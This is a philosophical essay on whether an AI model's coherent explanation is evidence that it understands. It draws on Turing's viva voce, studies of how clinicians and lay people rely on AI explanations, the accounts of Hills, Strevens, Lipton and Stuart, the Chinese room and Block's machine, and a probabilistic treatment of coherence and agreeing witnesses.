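# Whether a Coherent Explanation Shows That an Artificial Agent Understands

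## The inference from explaining to understanding

To understand why something happens is to grasp the reasons or causes behind it, not just to know that it happens. Most drivers know that an engine without oil will seize, but fewer could say why. Nobody can observe this grasp directly in another person, so people look for signs of it, and the sign they trust most is an explanation. Teachers ask pupils for their reasoning, and patients ask doctors why they need an operation. People now also ask for explanations from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to continue text and usually train them further to answer questions, reason in steps and use tools. The models can explain almost any subject fluently, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether their explanations are evidence of understanding, as a person's would be.

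### Turing's oral examination

The idea of examining a machine in this way predates machines capable of taking such a test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed to approach the question of whether machines can think through a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also answered objections, including one he called the argument from consciousness, which he found in a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions that it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it.

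Turing replied that, taken strictly, the demand rules out knowing that anyone thinks, because one could be sure that a machine or a person thinks only by being that machine or person. People do not hold each other to this standard. They use an oral examination, or *viva voce*, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Turing imagined an oral examination of a sonnet-writing machine. Its poem begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, which is correct, since the line would be a syllable short. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The machine agrees, but says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then objects that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial old gentleman, reminds one of Christmas, that Christmas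 is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

The examiner in this exchange cannot look inside the machine. He can only hear its reasons, which hold up when he changes the case. Turing claimed that if the answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, Jefferson could hardly go on calling them "an easy contrivance", by which Turing took him to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on now and then. He did not claim that the answers would prove understanding. They count as evidence because a recording could not have produced them, since it could not answer the question about Mr Pickwick. The examination is therefore only as strong as the set of alternative explanations it rules out, and in 1950 nobody had to consider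 a machine trained on a large part of everything ever written about sonnets.

### Explaining the engine and explaining oneself

The machine's first answer, "It wouldn't scan", is ambiguous in a way that Turing did not discuss. As a comment on the line, it is true whoever wrote the line, and a critic who had never composed a verse could make it. It also sounds like the machine's reason for choosing "summer's", but the machine may have chosen the word for some other reason.

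Suppose a car stalls on a hill, and a mechanic says that the thermostat had stuck shut, so coolant could not reach the radiator and the engine overheated. This is an explanation of a phenomenon, an account of why something in the world happened. When the customer asks how she found out, she says she felt the radiator and it was cold while the engine was hot. This is a self-explanation, an agent's account of how or why it produced its own answer or action. Her self-explanation could be false even if she is right about the engine. She may have guessed because she had already seen two cars of the same make with the same fault that week, and now remember only the radiator. She could also report her checks accurately and be wrong about the thermostat. Fitting a new thermostat and driving back up the hill would test her explanation of why the engine overheated, but not her account of how she reached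 it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the common complaint that language models cannot explain themselves confuses explaining with tracing a mechanism. When a user asks a model "why?", the model produces more output, which is "a domain-level story, not a mechanism-level trace". Like any causal explanation, such a story can be correct if it fits the structure of the domain. On this view, people are in the same position, since whatever process composes a person's reasons has no access to the workings of the brain. The argument is a reasonable defence of models' explanations of subjects such as engines and diseases, but it gives no reason to believe what models report about themselves.

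The inference from explaining to understanding starts with explanations of phenomena. An agent's explanations of its own actions become important later, when the question is whether it acted on the explanation it gave.

### How a language model comes to explain

Language models learn to produce explanations through training, not from hand-written rules. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*, developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. That text contains many explanations, from textbooks to repair forums, so a model that predicts it well will tend to produce text that resembles an explanation when the context calls for one. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Human raters label how well its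 outputs match the behaviour the developers want, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more frequent. "Reasoning" models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A rater can quickly see whether an explanation is clear and coherent, but she can tell whether it names the real cause only if she knows the subject or checks. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), Camilo Chacón Sartori, an AI researcher in Barcelona, describes this risk using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations (elegant, simple, unifying) and "likely" ones (probably true). Chacón Sartori says that developers train models for loveliness. This seems too strong, because the training text contains many true explanations and raters presumably mark down the errors they notice. But when raters miss an error, a pleasing false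 explanation earns the same reward as a true one that is equally pleasing.

### The argument in five steps

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a practical reason for treating an explanation as a sign of understanding. People want robust competence from a pilot or a doctor, meaning success that carries over to unfamiliar conditions. A track record is a poor guide to this because it takes time to gather and comes mostly from routine cases, and two people with identical records may perform very differently in a new situation. Asking someone to explain the principle, or to say what would happen under different conditions, takes a few minutes.

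On their account, the shortcut works because explaining and doing the work both rely on the same mental model, their term for an internal representation of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. Their example is also a mechanic, who knows that the radiator cools the engine fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can stop it from circulating. The mechanic can use that knowledge both to tell the customer what went wrong and to predict which repair will fix it.

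The following is this report's full reconstruction of the inference. Neither Turing nor the later writers state it in this form.

1. The agent gives a coherent explanation: its statements are consistent and support one another.
2. Coherent explanations from such agents are usually correct, in that they name the causes or reasons actually at work.
3. In such agents correct explanation and effective action covary: they tend to be present together and absent together.
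4. The best account of that covariation is one grasp of the matter that produces both.
5. So the agent probably understands.

"Effective action" here means an intervention or application that achieves its aim, whatever anyone says about it. The repaired car gets up the hill.

A conversation supplies only step 1. The rest is background belief about the kind of agent one is talking to, so the argument depends heavily on which agents "such agents" covers. For people, we have long experience to draw on. Queloz and Beckmann themselves limit the claim, writing that explaining well, predicting and coping with hard cases are difficult to do consistently without a mental model, "at least for human agents". Applying the argument to a language model requires evidence about language models, or a reason to think that they resemble people in the relevant respect. An examiner's thirty years of experience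 with students does not by itself provide either.

Inferring a single grasp from covariation also requires that no other account explain the covariation better. Suppose a trainee has a manual that lists the repair for each symptom and the reason for it. He reads out the reason and carries out the repair, so any error in the manual appears in both. His explanations and actions covary perfectly, but the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the manual. This alternative is a serious one for language models because their training text so often gives advice together with the reasons for it. Turing's examiner would catch the trainee by asking about a symptom that the manual leaves out, but it is much harder to know what a model's training text leaves out.

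The argument treats explaining as *evidence* of understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* that evaluations of AI often leave unclear whether a performance is supposed to constitute understanding or only to indicate it. If being able to explain were itself part of understanding, the argument would need fewer steps.

Chacón Sartori's March 2026 paper challenges the covariation. When we take an articulate agent to understand, he writes, we presuppose that "effective action and correct explanation covary, and that coherent explanation reliably signals both". He argues that this fails for current language models, citing experiments in two domains where actions and explanations succeeded at different rates. The inference also needs a single grasp behind both, which his sentence does not mention. If he is right, the inference already fails for lack of covariation.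 Even if the covariation holds, the trainee with the manual is still a difficulty.

### Relying on explanations in medicine

People already act on a model's explanations, and researchers have measured the effects in medicine. Xuhai Xu and colleagues published a study of skin diagnosis in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* says that lay people judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer, while clinicians proposed diagnoses for skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and cut it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Both were the largest effects of their kind in the study.

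Even a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis did not sway clinicians. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against her training, whereas a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion. On this reading, the lay participants had to infer that a coherent explanation was correct without an independent way to check it. The explanations swayed them whether or not the diagnosis was right.

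Expertise does not always protect people from accepting a wrong answer that seems well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but some physicians who had started out right switched to the model's wrong answer. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

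Those numbers are small, and a citation is not an explanation, though both give the reader a reason to accept the answer. The researchers also didn't assign the supportive-looking citations at random, so some of the gap may come from the questions, because a mistake that a source appears to support may be harder to spot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of bad advice in general, with a result in the same direction. The trial's 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions.

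Explanations can also improve how doctors use a model. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared how different kinds of explanation affected radiologists. They found that step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnostic accuracy and more appropriate reliance on the model, while a list of candidate diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can check each step against the scan. A patient reading the same steps can judge little except how well they fit together.

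## Whether being able to explain is part of understanding

The inference from explaining to understanding treats an explanation as evidence of something separate, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A patient can have either without the other. Some philosophers think the ability to explain is instead part of understanding, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. If they are right, an agent that cannot explain why something happens does not fully understand why it happens, and an agent that can explain it already has part of that understanding.

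### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues show why this distinction matters with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP finds the distance in a table of past measurements. EQUATION calculates it from Newtonian physics as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the objects in LOOK-UP's table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the distances right and EQUATION gets 76%.

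Two scientists agree on these scores but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he thinks performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding. Dr Decode thinks the scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances arise. Running the same test again would not settle the matter, since they disagree about how the scores relate to understanding.

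Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance), while LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers. One problem with such accounts is that a system can have a representation without using it. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she often misapplied it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded it.

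On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This fits everyday practice. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, when we evaluate someone's understanding we are guessing about her abilities, not her internal representations. But people could sensibly judge by abilities even if abilities were only a symptom of understanding. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP. If LOOK-UP's table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, it has no answer, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. So Dr Benchmark's mistake may have been stopping at one test rather than judging by performance. It is hard to decide which ability a run of successes reveals. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

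Neither program explains anything. Suppose someone added this sentence to every row of LOOK-UP's table: "Gravity speeds the object up steadily, so the distance grows with the square of the time." LOOK-UP would then give a correct explanation with every answer, while EQUATION would still print only a number. But LOOK-UP wouldn't seem to understand falling objects better than EQUATION does, because the new sentence would play no part in producing the distances, and LOOK-UP still couldn't give a distance for 2.5 seconds.

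Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that a philosopher might add to either kind of account. The first is that the model or ability must have come from the right kind of contact with the thing understood. For example, an AI therapist could have learned about a patient named Alex and be in exactly the same internal state that learning about a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have produced. If we say that it understands only the first Alex, we are relying on its history. The second requirement concerns experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl hasn't felt it, not that she doesn't know the definition.

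It is plausible that understanding love or grief requires experience, but much less plausible that understanding why an engine overheats does. The claim that understanding requires the right history is harder to dismiss. Some philosophers argue that a language model has the right connection to strawberries through the people who wrote its training text, many of whom had seen and eaten them. Critics reply that it would need senses and a body, or the intention to communicate. Whoever is right, an explanation in conversation is poor evidence about the speaker's history, because speakers with very different histories could give the same explanation.

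### Hills's six abilities

A child can learn from a reliable adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this familiar example to separate knowing why from understanding why: the child has the right answer but cannot explain how wiring starts a fire. The philosopher Alison Hills, in her 2016 paper *Understanding Why*, gives a detailed account of what the child lacks. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. In the mechanic's case, *p* is that the engine overheated and *q* is that the thermostat had stuck shut. Someone who understands why *p* believes both that *p* and that *q* is why *p*, and in the right circumstances she can do six things:

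1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar but not identical case, where *q′* is the reason why *p′*;
5. given the information that *p*, give the right explanation, *q*;
6. given the information that *p′*, give the right explanation, *q′*.

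A thermostat stuck *open* could serve as the similar case. It lets coolant flow to the radiator all the time, so the engine runs too cold. A mechanic who understands the overheating should be able to predict the cold engine from the stuck thermostat, and to suggest a stuck thermostat when a customer complains of a cold engine. The child can't make either kind of inference about wiring and fires.

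Of the accounts considered here, Hills's gives spoken explanation the largest role. On her account, the ability to explain in one's own words is part of understanding why, so an agent that lacks it falls short. But it is far from sufficient, because an agent could explain the stuck thermostat well and have no idea what happens when one sticks open. A single explanation is also only one exercise of the ability. Playing a sonata well is some evidence that a pianist can play the piano, but if she learned that one piece by rote, it would be little evidence that she could play another. So even if Hills is right, any particular explanation is only evidence of understanding.

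The six abilities are all abilities to explain, follow or infer, and a person could have them all and still be unable to repair anything. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, makes a related point about the literature in general. She accepts that abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions are part of what it is to understand why something is so, but argues that they are cognitive abilities of the sort found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how. If she is right, the definition of understanding doesn't guarantee that someone who understands why an engine overheats can fix it. Any covariation between explanation and effective action would have to be a fact about particular agents.

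### Grasping an explanation without being able to give it

Michael Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. By "explanation" he means a set of propositions with a certain structure, whether or not anyone ever states them. Grasping an explanation means grasping that the propositions are true and that they have the structure that makes them explanatory. On some theories of explanation, for example, they must form an argument whose conclusion is the thing to be explained.

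Grasping an explanation requires more than knowing that it is correct. Suppose, for simplicity, that Newton's theory of gravity is correct. A student knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that, given certain background conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. She therefore knows every proposition in a correct explanation and knows that they fit together, but Strevens says she does not understand Kepler's laws if she cannot see *how* they follow. He does not offer a theory of what this seeing consists in, and calls its nature perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. His account therefore gives no test for whether a machine understands.

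The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that people can understand things they have no explanation for. His clearest example involves an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who has played with an orrery may understand why the planets sometimes seem to reverse course across the night sky, yet be unable to put it into words and have to fetch the orrery to show a friend. Lipton takes an explanation to be something one can give, at least to oneself, so he concludes that this person understands without having one.

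Lipton found tacit understanding in science too. Physicists learn from worked problems and come to treat new problems as similar to the old ones, often without being able to say how they are similar. He also discussed an argument of Galileo's that anyone can put into words. Galileo tested the view that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. On that view, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because they weigh more. The contradiction shows that the speed of fall can't depend on weight. In Lipton's view, this argument gives understanding without an explanation, because it shows that the result *must* hold but not what causes it.

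Strevens replies that a person can grasp a proposition without being able to make it explicit. On his view, the person with the orrery grasps a correct explanation but cannot communicate it. He and Lipton therefore disagree about whether "explanation" should cover something a person cannot express, but they agree that the person with the orrery understands. This agreement matters more than the dispute for inferring understanding from speech. On both views, a spoken explanation is evidence of understanding, but an agent can understand without being able to give one.

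### Questions about what would have happened

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, gives "grasping" a testable meaning. As Chen and colleagues summarise him, seeing how things connect means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can anticipate how a change in one part will, or will not, change the others. Stephen Grimm, one of those colleagues, has likewise argued that grasping is an ability to manipulate such alternatives in thought.

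Turing's examiner already asked questions of this kind about the sonnet. On this account, understanding doesn't require a spoken explanation, since a mechanic could show that she knows the effect of a stuck thermostat by reaching for the right part. An explanation isn't sufficient either, because someone can recite it without knowing what follows when the case changes. Answers to the questions are better evidence, provided they are correct and the agent has not simply memorised them.

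### Whether the explanation has to be true

Young-earth creationists say that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Strevens thinks that even if their account has the form of a scientific explanation and they fully grasp its parts, they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the account is false. They understand only in a narrow, psychological sense, which requires an explanation to meet the internal standards for explanations but not to match the world. He adds that people almost never use "understand" in that sense without heavy qualification. A historian of chemistry can also understand the phlogiston theory of combustion, in the sense of being able to use it to explain things, without anyone supposing that the theory explains fire.

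A coherent explanation can therefore be good evidence of narrow understanding, or of understanding a theory, even when the theory is false. It is evidence of understanding why something in the world happens only if the explanation is also correct.

Catherine Elgin has long argued that literal truth is too strict a requirement for understanding. Science is full of idealisations, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, and people seem to understand more by using them. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) quotes passages in which Elgin describes understanding as knowing how to use one's commitments to further one's inquiries, for instance by drawing inferences and raising fruitful questions. On her view, a spoken explanation can be evidence of this capacity even if some of its sentences are false, but it does not replace the capacity.

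Strevens agrees that idealised models give understanding but denies that this makes truth optional. The ideal gas model falsely assumes that distant molecules exert no force on one another. When a scientist uses the model to explain why Boyle's law approximately holds, Strevens reads this assumption as the true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. EQUATION leaves out the air, which makes almost no difference to a steel ball dropped from a table but matters for a feather. Strevens's reading seems right to me in cases like these, so an examiner shouldn't mark down an AI model's explanation merely because it simplifies, but should ask whether the omission changes the result that the explanation is meant to account for.

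### A student, a craftsman and a fluent model

The table applies the accounts to three cases. The first is a student who recites a correct proof word for word but cannot see why any line follows from the one before. She resembles the student in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, who memorises many textbook facts and seems to understand very little. The second is a cabinetmaker who reliably chooses boards that will not warp, and can tell how a different cut or a damper room would affect them, but cannot say how he does it. The third is a language model that has just given a clear and correct explanation of why wood warps. The verdicts in the table are inferred from the accounts and are not the philosophers' own.

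| Account | Role of a spoken explanation | Student | Cabinetmaker | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | The ability to explain is required but not sufficient | Does not understand: cannot put the proof in her own words or adapt it | Understands at most partly: cannot explain in his own words | Open: depends on new cases, and on whether it has beliefs |
| Strevens | Not required or sufficient; evidence of grasp | Does not understand: does not see how the steps follow | Understands if he grasps a correct explanation that he cannot state | Open: depends on whether it grasps what it states |
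| Lipton | Not required or sufficient; evidence | Does not understand: has words without insight | Understands if his tacit knowledge concerns causes | Open: depends on what lies behind the words |
| Woodward and Grimm | Not required or sufficient; answers about changed cases are better evidence | Does not understand: lost when the problem changes | Understands, as far as his predictions reach | Open until someone changes the case |
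| Elgin | Not required or sufficient; need not be literally true | Does not understand: cannot use the proof in further inquiry | Understands to the extent that he can put his knowledge to use | Open: depends on what it can do with the explanation |

The accounts agree about the student, although her explanation is flawless. They disagree about the cabinetmaker because Hills requires him to explain in his own words. That requirement seems too strong for judging whether he understands wood, but more reasonable for judging whether he could train an apprentice or defend his choice to a customer. Understanding also comes in degrees, as Wei stresses. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit may count as understanding why in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. We can therefore say that the cabinetmaker partly understands.

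The model is in a different position because we don't yet know enough about it. A better explanation of why wood warps would not help much, since the student's proof was already perfect. Hills also requires belief, and philosophers dispute whether current AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts which define understanding as a kind of knowledge could accept other representations with similar causal or explanatory content in place of beliefs. The same change would suit Hills's account. I think it is fair, because otherwise the model would fail by definition, before anyone had tested its abilities.

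### The Chinese room and Block's machine

Two famous thought experiments about machines that behave as if they understood challenge ability-based accounts. In John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese writing. The person follows a book of instructions to find which characters to send back, and the people outside take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker. Suppose the people outside ask why a car overheated, and the person sends back the correct answer, that the thermostat was stuck. The person has given a correct explanation without knowing that the question was about a car.

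The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the "systems reply", which grants that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese but says that the whole system of person, book and room does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and leave the room, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. His critics say that this begs the question, because one person could have two sets of abilities, and the English speaker might have no access to what the Chinese-speaking part understood.

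The systems reply has some merit, because we often have to decide whose understanding is at issue. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) describes Bob, who is bad at identifying safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. The safety system cannot drive without Bob. One could say that Bob and the safety system together understand safe driving, although neither does alone. But that answer leaves out the useful fact that Bob will be dangerous in a hire car without the safety system. The systems reply has the same weakness. It attributes understanding to the whole system, but the only reason it gives for thinking there is any understanding is the behaviour that was in dispute.

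In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that is LOOK-UP on an enormous scale. Programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. At each point the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and returns the next remark. It would pass any oral examination of that length, including one full of "what if" questions, because the programmers have already answered them. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and therefore that intelligence cannot consist in good conversation.

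The usual reply to Block's look-up machine is that nobody could build it. If each of a hundred remarks had only ten sensible continuations, the machine would need to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This reply doesn't rescue the claim that the right behaviour simply *is* understanding, since Block needed only a machine we can coherently imagine. But behaviour can still be evidence of understanding, because if a real machine keeps answering well on questions nobody could have foreseen, it isn't doing so by pure look-up.

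Language models fall between Block's machine and a mechanic. They are far too small to store every conversation, but they may be repeating what they have read, like the trainee with the manual. A defender of the ability view can answer Block by adding that the ability must arise in the right way, and not from a list of stored answers. Chen and colleagues would class this as a hybrid account, and it seems to me the most defensible position. Accepting it, though, means conceding to Dr Decode that no conversation, however long, strictly amounts to understanding.

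### Stuart's pragmatic understanding

Some philosophers would deny that the model understands, no matter what it said in further conversation. Stuart defends an account of pragmatic understanding, the kind that goes with being able to do something. An agent understands a system in this way if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it "robustly and successfully" towards her goals, and is responsible, in the sense of praiseworthy, for having gained those skills.

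Stuart uses "skills" to mean something narrower than abilities. Most people can see what is in front of them, but they did nothing to earn this ability, and it would be odd to call it understanding. A radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray learned to do so through deliberate practice and controls how she does it, so she has a skill even if she cannot describe her method. The same is true of the cabinetmaker, so pragmatic understanding doesn't require a spoken explanation. An explanation isn't sufficient for it either, though a well-crafted one may be evidence of a skill in explaining.

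Stuart argues that algorithms cannot be responsible for what they do, because a responsible agent must be aware of the consequences of her actions and have control over them. On his view, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is when it outputs a structure. It also cannot control its actions, because an algorithm is a set of rules and rules do not act for reasons. AlphaFold may have extraordinary abilities, but it is not responsible for them and so has no pragmatic understanding. Stuart also argues that grasping an explanation is often a skill. If so, AI also lacks explanatory understanding, at least wherever such a skill is necessary.

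AI can still *promote* understanding. A biologist who learns to use AlphaFold becomes more skilled with the program and, through it, with proteins, much as a carpenter becomes skilled with a hammer. A laboratory can also combine the program's abilities with its members' skills and responsibility, so that the group understands protein folding better than it would without the program.

I doubt that praise belongs in the definition. Suppose a surgeon could implant a mechanic's command of engines in a woman who had never opened a bonnet. The next morning she diagnoses, repairs and explains faults, and copes with an engine she has never seen. She deserves no credit for this, but it would be very odd to say she doesn't understand engines. Stuart himself allows a "deviant" form of understanding that earns no praise, as when an adult learns a new traffic sign with hardly any effort, though he thinks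 such cases are of little interest to philosophers of science. They suggest to me that understanding depends on what a person has acquired, not on the effort she is praised for.

Stuart could drop the requirement of praise and keep the requirement of intentional action, which the woman with the implant still meets. That would be a better argument against AI, but he doesn't really make it. He acknowledges that it is contentious whether AI can act intentionally or bear responsibility, and goes along with what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI. His remark that skills, unlike abilities, cannot be programmed also fits language models badly, because they learn most of what they can do through training. He would presumably say that training is something developers do to a model, not practice the model engages in, but this again assumes that the model is not an agent.

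Zhang and colleagues do not make this assumption. They characterise a subject's understanding of something by the outputs it produces from relevant inputs. A "verifier" decides which inputs are relevant and judges the outputs. The subject may be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine. Their definition shows that one can describe understanding without mentioning responsibility, but not that one should, because they deliberately set no threshold for when a subject understands.

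Stuart wants a stricter condition because, he says, if certain abilities were enough, we would have to credit calculators, telescopes and particle colliders with understanding, since their abilities far outstrip ours. This is a good objection to the view that any impressive ability is enough. It doesn't apply to Hills's list, because a calculator cannot explain why a sum comes out as it does or apply the reason to a new problem. A language model can at least appear to do both.

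## Whether a coherent explanation is likely to be correct

Step 2 of the inference from explaining to understanding assumes that an agent's coherent explanations are usually correct. A reader can tell from the text alone whether the statements in an explanation are consistent and support one another, but someone has to look at the engine to find out whether they identify the real cause.

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of claims as coherent if the others support each one, meaning that it becomes more probable when we assume they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Any two of these claims make the third more probable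 without implying it, but all three could still be false.

A coherent explanation can also have an equally coherent alternative. A broken water pump could make the engine overheat while the radiator stayed cold, just as a stuck thermostat could. Both explanations are coherent, so the mechanic can't tell from coherence alone which part to replace.

Coherence also differs from fluency, how easily the words read, and from detail, how many separate claims the explanation makes. A mechanic who mumbles can still explain a fault coherently, and a fluent, detailed explanation can contradict itself. Explanations from language models tend to have all three qualities, so it is hard for a reader to tell which one she is responding to.

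### Lovely and likely explanations

Chacón Sartori complains that developers train models for "lovely" explanations at the expense of "likely" ones, a distinction that Lipton drew for another purpose. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, defines a lovely explanation as one that would provide a great deal of understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct, but it isn't lovely at all. Lipton's marks of a lovely explanation include simplicity, unity, precise claims, a description of a mechanism and coverage of many kinds of phenomena.

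Lipton argued that scientists use a hypothesis's loveliness, meaning how well it would explain the evidence if it were true, as a guide to its likeliness, meaning how probable it is. He thought this described much scientific reasoning well, but he did not think it showed that the reasoning was reliable. He asked why we should expect the world to be the way the loveliest explanation says it is.

Lipton also used a comparison with natural selection to explain why the hypotheses that scientists judge likely tend to be the lovely ones. If scientists select hypotheses for loveliness, the ones that survive will be lovely. Training on human preferences is also a selection process, so by his reasoning we should expect a model's explanations to match what raters judge to be good, whether or not the raters are right.

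Scientists have an advantage over raters here, because a scientist's hypothesis has to account for observations she did not choose, while a rater may see only a question and an answer. But Chacón Sartori makes an empirical claim about how much preference training favours loveliness over truth, and he does not test it. One could test it by training one copy of a model on raters' preferences and another on explanations checked against measurements, then comparing how often each copy's explanations are correct.

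### Witnesses who agree

Lewis argued that coherence can be evidence of truth. If several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the best explanation is that the story is true. Each report alone is weak evidence, but there are so many false stories a witness could tell that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all told the same one.

Suppose that 10% of overheating cars have a stuck thermostat. A mediocre mechanic blames the thermostat in 60% of the cases where it is stuck and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. She is six times as likely to blame it when it is stuck as when it isn't, and statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. If she blames the thermostat, multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by six gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40% that she is right. If another mechanic of the same quality examines the car separately and agrees, the odds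 rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. If the first mechanic just repeats her diagnosis, the probability stays at 40%.

| Diagnoses of a stuck thermostat | Probability that it is stuck |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One mechanic | 40% |
| One mechanic, who says it twice | 40% |
| Two mechanics, one of whom copies the other half the time | 49% |
| Two independent mechanics | 80% |
| Two independent mechanics who blame the thermostat equally often whether or not it is stuck | 10% |

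Let A be the claim that the thermostat is stuck, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two diagnoses. The diagnoses are independent if P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A). That is, once we know whether the thermostat is stuck, hearing one diagnosis doesn't help us predict the other. If the second mechanic copies the first half the time, she will agree with a correct diagnosis 80% of the time and with a wrong one 55% of the time, so her agreement is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

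The last row of the table concerns a dispute between Lewis and Laurence BonJour. Lewis held that each witness must have at least a little initial credibility. BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough. Michael Huemer showed in 1997, and Olsson proved more generally in 2002, that Lewis was right under the standard definitions of independence and lack of credibility. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of one, so multiplying the odds by it any number of times leaves them unchanged. Huemer now thinks the standard definitions capture the two ideas badly, but giving them up means departing from how probability theory normally handles evidence.

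Even when both conditions hold, agreement may raise a probability without making it high. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* also draws this distinction. If only one overheating car in a thousand had a stuck thermostat, two independent diagnoses of a stuck thermostat would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 3.5%.

### When extra detail helps

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected in 1994 that making a story more coherent can make it less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with an animal called Tweety. Jane says Tweety is a bird, and Carl says Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick says Tweety is a penguin, which makes the claims fit together well. But all three claims together are less probable than Jane's and Carl's together, because some flightless birds are not penguins.

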